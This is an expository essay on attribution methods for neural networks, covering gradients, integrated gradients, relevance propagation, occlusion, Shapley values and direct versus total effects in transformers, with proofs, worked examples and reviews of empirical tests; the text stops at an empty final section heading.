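# Attribution scores for neural networks and the downstream processing they leave out

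## What attribution scores measure

An attribution method divides responsibility for one output of a neural network among the network's inputs or internal parts, giving each pixel, word or component a number. Engineers use these numbers to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might use them to find the part of a scan that led to a diagnostic network's prediction.

A neural network is a chain of functions. The input $x$ goes into a first layer, the result goes into a second, and so on up to the last:

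$$f(x) = f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x))\dots)$$

The output of interest is often a logit, the raw score for a class or a next word before the network converts it to a probability. An attribution score is a claim about how much one part of the computation, such as an input pixel or a component of layer $k$, contributed. Downstream processing is everything the network computes after that part. Later layers can cancel a signal, amplify it or use it for something else, so a score that leaves them out may be accurate about the part and still mislead about the output.

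Most scores also require a baseline to compare the input with. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of input $x_i$ relative to a baseline $x'$. The paper justifies the baseline on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence. A network has no built-in way to represent an absent pixel, so the user has to choose an input that stands for absence, such as a black image for a vision model or a vector of zeros for text.

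### Scores for inputs

The gradient is the simplest score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) applied it to image classifiers by taking the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, $\partial S_c / \partial I$, at a given image. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the layers, so the gradient includes all the downstream processing, but it represents each layer only by its slope at a single point. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem using a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero.

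Gradient times input, $x_i \, \partial f/\partial x_i$, extends a calculation from linear models, where the coefficient times the feature's value is exactly what the feature adds to the output. It converts a sensitivity into an amount, but it can still understate a feature's contribution where the function is flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the output is 0.993 above its value at zero but the score is 0.034.

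Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by looking at the whole stretch between baseline and input. One walks in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, takes the gradient at each point, averages, and multiplies by the distance moved in each coordinate:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

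In practice this takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations. On the exponential example it returns the full 0.993. The result includes the effect of all the later layers, now over a finite range, but the intermediate points on the line may be inputs quite unlike anything in the training data.

If one adds the scores of all the inputs, the integrand becomes the rate of change of $f$ along the line, and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

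$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is called completeness. It is appealing because, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, so a score of 0.3 stands for 0.3 units of output. How much else completeness guarantees is a harder question, which some proofs address.

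Relevance propagation (LRP, for layer-wise relevance propagation) also goes backwards from the output, but it shares out a quantity where the gradient multiplies slopes. The output value is the initial relevance. Under the basic rule, the z-rule, a neuron $i$ with activation $x_i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to the later neuron $j$. Each neuron collects relevance in proportion to what it put in, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. The backward pass does visit every later layer. What it retains of them depends on the sharing rule, and some rules in use retain very little.

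LRP's rules depend on how the layers are built, so two networks that compute the same function can get different LRP scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect and rule it out with an axiom they call implementation invariance. The axiom seems right for scores on inputs, but it can't be a general requirement for scores on internal components, because two implementations may not have the same components.

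Occlusion dispenses with the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered one portion of an image after another with a grey square and watched the classifier's output, to find out whether the model was locating the object or going by its surroundings. The score of a patch $p$ is

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

The whole network runs again on the image with a patch covered, so the score includes every downstream response, including the response to the grey square itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the same difference in output for the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) and adds that it means little unless training included inputs with missing tokens. Because the rest of the image is unchanged, if two patches carry the same information,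 covering either one may not change the output, and both then score near zero.

Shapley values deal with that by varying what else is present. They come from a result of 1953 in game theory on how to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the $d$ features, which together form the set $N$, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Let the features arrive in random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders:

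$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

(Occlusion amounts to considering only the orders in which $i$ arrives last.) Each $v(S)$ is a full run of the network, so the scores take all the downstream processing into account. They add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The obstacle is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$. Users also have to decide what a network should receive in place of an absent feature. They can insert a baseline value regardless of the other features, or average over values that occur together with the features still present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two options agree only when the features are independent, which real features seldom are.

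These methods can disagree even on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the entire change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is always the smaller along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value assigns one half to each, because whichever variable is changed from its baseline second produces the change. Occlusion assigns 1 to each, for a total of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who recommended integrated gradients, conceded that preferring its answer to the Shapley one was "somewhat subjective".

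### Scores inside the network

Understanding scores for internal components requires some knowledge of transformers, the networks behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a running sum for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately. Both take input from the residual stream ("reading") and add their output back to it ("writing").

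At each position, an attention head forms a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and many papers have displayed the weights as importance scores. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, calls this reading "abstract and ill-defined". Each weight measures how much of a vector went into one average. It doesn't reflect what the vector contained or any of the downstream computation.

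Chaszczewicz recounts the dispute that followed. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights did not correlate consistently with gradients or with the effect of leaving a word out, and that quite different weights often produced nearly the same output. In one of their examples, a model is told that John travelled to the garden and that Sandra travelled to the garden, and must say where Sandra is. Shifting attention from Sandra's "garden" to John's barely changes the answer, but this is a rather weak illustration because the word is the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the alternative weights had been found separately for each input, and that nobody had shown that a single trained model would produce them. When they trained such a model, its weights stayed closer to the originals than the separately found weights had. They concluded only that the experiments so far had failed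 to rule out attention weights as an explanation, not that the weights are the one faithful account of a model.

Projection onto the output has a much firmer definition. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, set out the steps. The final residual stream $r$ at a position is the sum of everything the components wrote there, $r = \sum_i C^i$. The model rescales $r$ and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. If one fixes the rescaling factor at the value it took in that run, the logit of token $t$ is linear in $r$:

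$$\ell_t = w_t \cdot r + b_t = \sum_i w_t \cdot C^i + b_t$$

The score of component $i$ is its own term, $w_t \cdot C^i$. This includes only the last linear step of the downstream computation. Later heads and MLP layers may also have used $C^i$ as input, but any effect it had on their outputs is counted in their scores rather than in the score of component $i$.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, express the difference in terms of causal inference. Let $Y$ be the logit, $u$ the prompt, $Z$ the component, $z$ its ordinary value, $z'$ a replacement, and $M$ all the other components. Writing $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ for setting a variable by hand, the total effect of the replacement is

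$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z))$$

and the direct effect is

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z', M = m(u))) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z))$$

where $m(u)$ means that every other component keeps the value it had in the original run. Ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, an average or some other stand-in and lets the rest of the network respond, measures the total effect. When the stand-in is the component's own value from a different run, the procedure goes by the name of activation patching. Projection gives the direct effect of replacing the component by zero, apart from the sign.

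A head's direct effect can differ greatly from the effect of ablating it. A head that writes only at an earlier position in the text has no direct effect on the final prediction, because its contribution must pass through a later head to get there, yet the prediction may depend entirely on that head. The direct effect can also be the larger of the two. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components make up the remaining 0.3.

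### A worked example

Suppose a network has three components that each write to a running sum. Component A writes 2. Component B then reads that value and writes −0.8 times it, which is −1.6. Component C writes 1 and depends on neither A nor B. The output is 2 − 1.6 + 1 = 1.4.

| Component | Direct score | Fall in output on removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| B | −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
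| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.4 |

The direct scores add up to the output, so they satisfy completeness against a baseline of zero. If A is removed, B has nothing left to cancel and writes zero, while C still writes 1. The output therefore falls by 0.4, from 1.4 to 1. A's direct score overstates the effect of removing it by a factor of five.

The gradient does better here because it includes the path through B. If $a$ is A's contribution, the output is $a - 0.8a + 1$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is 0.2. Multiplying that by A's contribution of 2 gives 0.4. The system is linear, so the slope is the same from $a = 2$ down to $a = 0$. The z-rule also gives A a score of 0.4. It assigns 2, −1.6 and 1 to the three components, then adds B's −1.6 to A's score because A is B's only input.

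This depends heavily on linearity. Suppose B instead writes $-\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.4)$, so that it ignores the first 0.4 of whatever A writes and cancels the rest. With $a = 2$, every component writes what it wrote before, and removing A still lowers the output by 0.4. But B fully cancels any small change in $a$, so the slope at $a = 2$ is zero and gradient times activation gives A a score of 0. Integrating the slope from 0 to 2 recovers the 0.4.

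The scores in the removal column don't add up to the total because B's −1.6 is counted twice, once in B's row and once within A's 0.4. If B is left out because it is only a channel for A, the scores for A and C sum to 1.4. The Shapley column averages A's contribution over the two possible orders of A and B. A adds 2 when it comes before B and 0.4 when it comes after, so its score is 1.2.

The total effect can miss a component's contribution, so it shouldn't be treated as the true score that the others approximate. McGrath and colleagues describe two toy circuits in which a component $x$, normally equal to the input $u$, feeds an output $y = x + f(x, u)$. In the first, $f = -x$, so a later part always cancels $x$ and the output is always zero. In the second, $f$ is a backup that is zero as long as $x = u$ and jumps to $u$ if anything disturbs $x$. Setting $x$ to zero has the same direct effect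 in both circuits and a total effect of zero in both, even though $x$ supplied the entire output of the second circuit in the original run. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether credit belongs to the component that produced the output or to the backup that would have replaced it, and ablation alone isn't enough to decide.

### Wrong scores and other questions

Faithfulness is the degree to which scores match what the network does. It is distinct from looking convincing to people: a heatmap that neatly covers the dog in a photograph looks right even if the network went by the grass. It also has no definite meaning until someone names an intervention or a known fact to check the scores against. Madsen and colleagues build this into their definition, which is relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. The scores must predict the change in the logit before anyone intervenes,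 and the prediction must fall within the tolerance,

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

with $\Delta \ell$ the observed change and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ the predicted one. They further require that training has prepared the model for the altered states. That requirement suits the authors, whose company, Guide Labs, designed a language model to meet it; few networks have had their attention heads swapped during training. The condition on prediction applies to any model.

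By this standard, A's score of 2 is perfectly faithful to removing A while holding B at −1.6, but badly unfaithful to removing A and letting B respond. A score can therefore be criticized for two different reasons. It may be wrong, meaning that it doesn't give the quantity its user claims it does. Examples are an integrated-gradients calculation with too few steps, whose scores don't add up to the change in output, and a direct effect presented as a forecast of ablation. Alternatively, the score may be correct but measure a different quantity from the one the reader had in mind.

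Sarpong and Commey give an example of the second kind. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, integrated gradients from the baseline $(0,0)$ gives one half to each input. From the baseline $(1,0)$ it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ has changed. They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, path and other settings. This must be right up to a point, but almost any score can be defended by finding a question to which it is the correct answer, so the question needs to be fixed beforehand. Heatmaps are rarely presented with the question they answer, and a reader who sees a bright region will probably assume that the output depended on that region, which is a claim about a total effect.

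### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have tested such claims in several ways, each of which can settle only some of them. Proofs apply to every network that meets their assumptions. They can show that a backward rule must lose information from the later layers, or that scores can have the right sum and still leave a question about the model undecided. Randomisation tests replace a network's trained weights with random ones and compare the heatmaps. A heatmap that hardly changes cannot reflect what the network learned, but passing this test does not show that a heatmap is correct. Removal tests delete the inputs with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms partly because they distrusted this procedure, since the output may fall because the altered image is unnatural rather than because the feature is missing.

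Other experimenters plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the scores reveal it. This gives them a known right answer, at least for models with planted shortcuts. In language models, researchers can ablate heads and layers directly to compare direct and total effects. They can also use these ablations to check gradient estimates, which take less compute, and attribution graphs, which trace an output back through a model's internal features. Atmospheric and environmental scientists have a similar problem. They infer where a material came from using a tracer, a substance or isotope ratio that may change on the way to the detector. For air pollution, they can compare the share they assign to a source by tagging its emissions with the change they get when they switch the source off in a model, much like the 2 and the 0.4 for component A.

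## Proofs that some backward rules lose the later layers

The gradient and relevance propagation have the same basic form. Both start at the output with a vector that is zero except at the chosen class, and both multiply it by one matrix per layer until they reach the input. For the gradient, each matrix holds the layer's weights, with zeros for the neurons that ReLU has switched off. Relevance propagation uses a matrix of shares, in which the entry $Z_{ij}$ is the fraction of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$ in the layer before. For a network with $n$ layers the scores of the inputs are

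$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, e_k f_k(x)$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ and $e_k$ is the vector that selects it. The matrices of the last layers are on the right, next to the class. If the product of the earlier matrices turns every vector into nearly the same one, it no longer matters what the last layers did.

Under the z-rule the shares can be negative or larger than one. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, recall an earlier result that in a network of linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small window) this rule gives exactly gradient times input. It therefore has the same noisy heatmaps, and it becomes unstable when a denominator is close to zero. The z-plus rule avoids both problems by counting only the positive contributions:

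$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\, R_j$$

Here $(t)^+$ is $t$ if $t$ is positive and zero otherwise, so a neuron with a negative contribution to $j$ receives no relevance from $j$. Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and the LRP setting called $\alpha1\beta0$ all use this rule. The shares of any one neuron's relevance lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

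The z-plus rule produces much cleaner heatmaps, but it discards the evidence against a class. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) interprets a negative score as evidence against the presence of a class. With z-plus, no pixel can get a negative score as long as the logit is positive.

### The shrinking cone

Sixt and colleagues prove a theorem about long products of such matrices. Let $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$ be non-negative matrices that can be multiplied together, with bounded sizes and no zero columns, and suppose that the sequence approaches a limit. If the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, then

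$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = c\,\gamma^T$$

The right-hand side is a rank-one matrix, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector $c$. Mathematicians had known similar results for square matrices since the 1970s.

The columns of $A_1$, drawn as arrows, span a cone. Every column of $A_1A_2$ is a sum of those arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone, and the next matrix mixes the new columns in the same way. The proof tracks the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns. Mixing never makes this cosine smaller, and it can't exceed 1, so it converges. If it converged to a value below 1, it would have to keep growing by some fixed factor, which is impossible. The cosine therefore converges to 1 and the angle shrinks to zero, unless the limit is one of the excluded matrices.

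Multiplying a rank-one matrix by any vector $v$ gives

$$c\,\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

and $\gamma^T v$ is just a number. Choosing another class, or changing the weights of the last layer, changes $v$ and hence that number, but the pattern $c$ stays the same. Since software normally rescales a heatmap before displaying it, the most that can survive of the number is its sign. The map for "cat" is then the map for "dog".

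For example, suppose a network has two neurons in every layer and the same matrix of shares at each step, with columns $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. If each logit is 1, the maps for the first and second classes are the first and second columns, respectively, of the product of these matrices.

| Number of matrices | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
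| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

With one layer, the two classes have different top-scoring inputs, but with two, the first input scores highest in both maps. Sixteen layers would reduce the gap to about $4 \times 10^{-9}$.

The two-neuron case also shows why the theorem needs its conditions. For columns $(a, 1-a)$ and $(b, 1-b)$ the gap is $a - b$, which is also the determinant of the matrix. Determinants multiply, so the gap after several layers is the product of the layers' gaps. With non-negative entries the gap is at most 1 in size, and it reaches 1 only when the columns are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are orthogonal. With negative entries it can be larger. The columns $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1.5)$ also sum to 1, so they conserve relevance too, but their gap is 2, so the total gap doubles with every such layer.

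Networks have finitely many layers, so it matters how fast the columns converge. Sixt and colleagues simulated this using random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers. After seven multiplications, the columns were the same up to rounding error.

### Measurements on trained networks

Trained weight matrices differ from random ones, so Sixt and colleagues also tested three trained networks. One had six layers and was trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. The other two, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were trained to classify ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is deeper and has connections that skip layers. All the results come from 200 validation images.

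Their own test, cosine similarity convergence, measures the collapse directly. It replaces the relevance at a chosen layer with a random vector and propagates it back as usual, then repeats this with a second random vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the two results. A cosine of 1 for all such vectors means that the backward pass has lost everything about the starting vector except its scale and sign. With five random vectors per image, nearly every modified rule reached at least 0.99. The z-rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. For z-plus, even the six-layer network had a median above 0.999999, so the problem isn't confined to very deep networks.

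They also compared each image's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using SSIM, a structural similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The methods that converged scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

In the last test, Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights, starting from the final layer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had introduced this test and reported that guided backpropagation failed it. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept those maps identical even when early layers were random, but their corrected version still failed, as did all the other converging methods. The SSIM stayed close to 1 well after randomisation had reached the convolutional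 layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z-plus map, as the rank-one formula allows, so they also computed the SSIM with the map inverted and kept the higher value. Some similarity is legitimate because certain features are irrelevant both before and after randomisation, as *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out, but this can hardly explain values near 1 when other methods' maps changed a good deal on the same images.

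The theorem covers only some of the "many" methods mentioned in the paper's title. It applies to z-plus and the other rules of deep Taylor decomposition, which also produce non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues found no proof for PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weights by signal directions estimated from data. They relied instead on measurements from a single set of patterns.

### Negative scores and local convergence

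DeepLIFT compares the activations for an image with those for a reference input, such as a blurred copy, and propagates the differences. It keeps positive and negative contributions in separate accounts, but the accounts feed each other. The positive account of a neuron collects positive relevance through positive weights and negative relevance through negative weights:

$$R^+_{l} = M_{>0} \odot \big( (W^+)^T R^+_{l+1} + (W^-)^T R^-_{l+1} \big)$$

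The mask $M_{>0}$ selects the neurons whose activation rose above the reference. When Sixt and colleagues removed the second term and the matching term for negative contributions, two separate chains of matrices remained, and the altered method converged. Since they changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that mixing the signs keeps DeepLIFT from converging.

A few negative entries aren't enough to prevent convergence, however. The $\alpha\beta$ family of LRP rules weights positive shares by $\alpha$ and negative shares by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The common choice of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ still converged. Weights of 5 and 4 mostly prevented convergence on VGG-16 but produced noisy maps. They didn't prevent it on ResNet-50.

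Convolutions slow the collapse. In a 1×1 convolution, each position in the image passes relevance only to itself, so columns for different positions are orthogonal, the case the theorem excludes. The theorem still applies within each position, so each position ends up with its own fixed pattern, and the later layers can change only how bright each position is relative to the others. Larger kernels overlap and pass relevance between neighbours, so the patterns gradually merge.

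This also happens with composite rules, the most common answer to the problem, which use the z-rule in the final dense layers and an $\alpha\beta$ rule in the convolutions. On VGG-16 the composite maps responded to randomised weights, but the response looked like local rescaling. The dense layers could change how bright a region was but could not bring out different details within it. ResNet-50 benefited even less, because its averaging layer sends the same vector back to every position and its last convolutions work on a grid of only 7×7. Sarpong and Commey describe composite maps as empirically more faithful than those of any single rule. That is compatible with the measurements, since a map that shows which region matters is better than one that shows nothing about the class, but the detail inside the region remains suspect.

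Contrastive rules are another attempted repair. One version subtracts the map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class, and another introduces negative entries in the final layer only. Both make the maps respond to the class. Sixt and colleagues reply that the earlier layers still converge, so subtraction only magnifies the small difference between two nearly equal maps. They add that more dense layers would undo the change to the final layer. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes a competition between classes, in which a pixel keeps a positive score only if no other class scores higher there. This can't help once a rule has fully converged, because the maps then differ only in scale. The class with the largest logit keeps all its positive scores, so its map doesn't change.

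Sixt and colleagues concede that the defect may do little harm in some applications. Other researchers had used z-plus to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local, low-level features are predictive and the disease affects the whole brain, so the image contains little conflicting evidence. I would accept this only for locating such features, because the map would look the same if the network's later layers had learned to ignore them.

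### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Guided backpropagation fails differently. At each ReLU it passes a value back only if the neuron was active and the value itself is positive. This makes the backward pass non-linear, so a theorem about matrix products doesn't cover it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already analysed this method in a three-layer convolutional network with random Gaussian weights. They proved that, with enough filters, the map for every class $k$ is approximately the image itself, up to scale:

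$$s_k(x) \approx x$$

For each image patch $y$, the backward rule adds up the filters $w$ that respond to the patch and have a positive weight to the class, each multiplied by that weight. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond satisfy $w \cdot y > 0$, so their average points along $y$. The sum is therefore a scaled copy of the patch, and the copies from all the patches together reconstruct the image. The ordinary gradient also includes filters with negative class weights, which cancel the positive ones on average and leave only noise.

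Larger patches need more filters, so convolution helps by keeping the patches small. For patches of 3×3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network treats the whole image as one patch. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a reduced image, it gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

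With trained weights, the backward map recovers only part of the input image. Early filters often detect edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map resembles a clean line drawing. To explain why this drawing doesn't depend on the class, Nie and colleagues argue that all the neurons in VGG-16's first dense layer have nearly the same backward map. They infer this from the similar histograms of the neurons' weights. This is the weakest step in the argument, because two neurons can have identical histograms even if their weights apply to quite different inputs.

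Their experiments are more convincing about trained networks. They computed maps for two random classes on 10,000 ImageNet images, and the distance between the two maps was far larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby". This changed the gradient map a lot but barely changed the guided map. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the guided map was almost the same whether the dense layers were trained or random.

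### Newer rules for transformers

Transformers raise the question again because they contain operations that the older rules were not designed for. An attention head compares "query" and "key" vectors and passes the results through softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors. CP-LRP, an earlier variant of relevance propagation, holds the attention weights fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. The queries and keys get none, so the method leaves out how the weights were computed. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also failed to redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks.

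Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, set out to cover the whole path. Where the network multiplies attention weights by values, they give half of the relevance to each factor. At normalisation layers they pass relevance through unchanged, since a direct linear approximation would lose about 99% of it to a constant term. For a softmax with inputs $z_i$, outputs $s_i$ and incoming relevance $R'_i$, their rule is

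$$R_i = z_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

AttnLRP's rule for softmax doesn't conserve relevance among the inputs. It assigns the remainder to a constant because softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. Forcing exact conservation can make the scores extremely large. In one example with a language model, two older rules produced scores of the order of $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's lay between −4 and 4. Calculating AttnLRP scores takes about as long as one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to forecasting models and writes it as the input times a gradient with modified local derivatives.

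Achtibat and colleagues evaluated the scores by deleting tokens or image patches in order of relevance. With the language model LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on Wikipedia text, compared with 1.72 and 7.85 for CP-LRP. On question answering with Mixtral 8x7b, the token that AttnLRP ranked most relevant was in the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP.

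The attention rules made much less difference for vision transformers. Achtibat and colleagues replaced the standard rule in these models' linear layers with the $\gamma$-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's total. This change alone raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP reached 6.19. The rule turns into z-plus as $\gamma$ grows, and users have to tune $\gamma$ for each model and dataset. Deletion scores may be a poor guide for this tuning, because on photographs of a single object a map can score well by highlighting the object, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

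*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) checks the newer rules against the effect of leaving out one input at a time. Its first example is the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. The equal-split rule gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

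The same thing happened in a trained model. You et al. built two attention networks without softmax that computed the same function of small digit images but multiplied their matrices in a different order. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can be consistent between implementations without agreeing with the effects of removal.

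They then tested both methods on BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On short sentences, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which ignores how attention weights arise. Most of the gain came from the later half of the network. Holding the attention weights fixed in the last six layers gave 0.55, against 0.29 for the first six. On longer reviews, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. In deletion tests, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences and CP-LRP did better on the long reviews.

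You et al. suspect that the softmax rule is the reason leaving out part of the computation improves the scores. The rule relies on the slope at a single point. Suppose a softmax has two inputs, both equal to 10, so that each output is 0.5, and let the first output have a relevance of 1 and the second none. The rule gives the inputs scores of 5 and −5. But setting the first input to zero removes almost all of the first output, which corresponds to a score of about 1, and setting the second to zero roughly doubles the first output, which corresponds to about −1. Both of the rule's scores are therefore about five times too large. A backward rule that passes through every later layer can thus be less accurate than one that skips a step.

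Leave-one-out is occlusion of one input at a time, so it has the same weaknesses as occlusion and is an imperfect standard. You et al. tested only BERT and the small attention networks, so the ranking of the two methods may not hold for larger models. Even the better result on short sentences, 0.52, corresponds to only about a quarter of the variance in the leave-one-out scores.

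## Proofs about scores that add up to the output

Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid the faults of the backward rules above. Their scores take every layer into account, are the same for any two networks that compute the same function, and add up to the change in output from the baseline. Even so, a short proof shows that people can't rely on these scores to answer several of the most common questions about what a network does.

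### The axioms and their appeal

Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms because no empirical test they could think of showed whether a poor result came from an unnatural altered input, a fault in the model or a fault in the attribution method. An axiom avoids this problem because one can prove that a method satisfies it on every network without altering any images.

They described completeness as a check that the accounting is comprehensive, which matters most when people use the model's numeric output directly, as when setting insurance premiums. Completeness implies a weaker axiom called sensitivity, which requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output differs too. Another axiom, linearity, requires that if a model's output is a weighted average of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted average of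 theirs. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows why completeness has to refer to a baseline. A constant function with the value 5 depends on none of its inputs, so every score should be zero, and the scores can't add up to 5. Their sum does equal the change in output from the baseline, which is also zero.

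These axioms appealed partly because a few of them seemed to single out one method. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along a path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They said that, among these methods, only the one using a straight line always gives equal scores to inputs with equal roles and equal values. Other researchers found counterexamples to these claims. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) refutes a similar claim by Xu and colleagues using a path that doubles back on itself. The resulting method satisfies the stated axioms but gives negative scores where no average over paths that never double back could.

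*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* repairs the argument by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if moving the inputs from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average scores over one-way routes. Integrated gradients belongs to this family, but so does the Shapley value, which averages over routes that change one feature at a time. Choosing between them requires further axioms, such as one that changing a feature's units must leave the scores unchanged.

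Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a corresponding proof for Shapley values, showing that only these scores meet three requirements. The scores must add up to the model's output minus its average output, which their method, SHAP, uses as the baseline. An absent feature must get a score of zero. The scores must also satisfy consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. The proof uses a 1985 theorem from game theory, whose symmetry axiom Lundberg and Lee considered redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves the same uniqueness result with a restricted form of symmetry among its assumptions.

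Lundberg and Lee also showed that one can compute Shapley values by regression, fitting a linear function to the model's outputs for different subsets of the features. The full set and the empty set get infinite weight, so the fit has to match the model exactly on both. Completeness requires only these two matches, because it means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, whatever its outputs elsewhere.

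### Different functions with the same score

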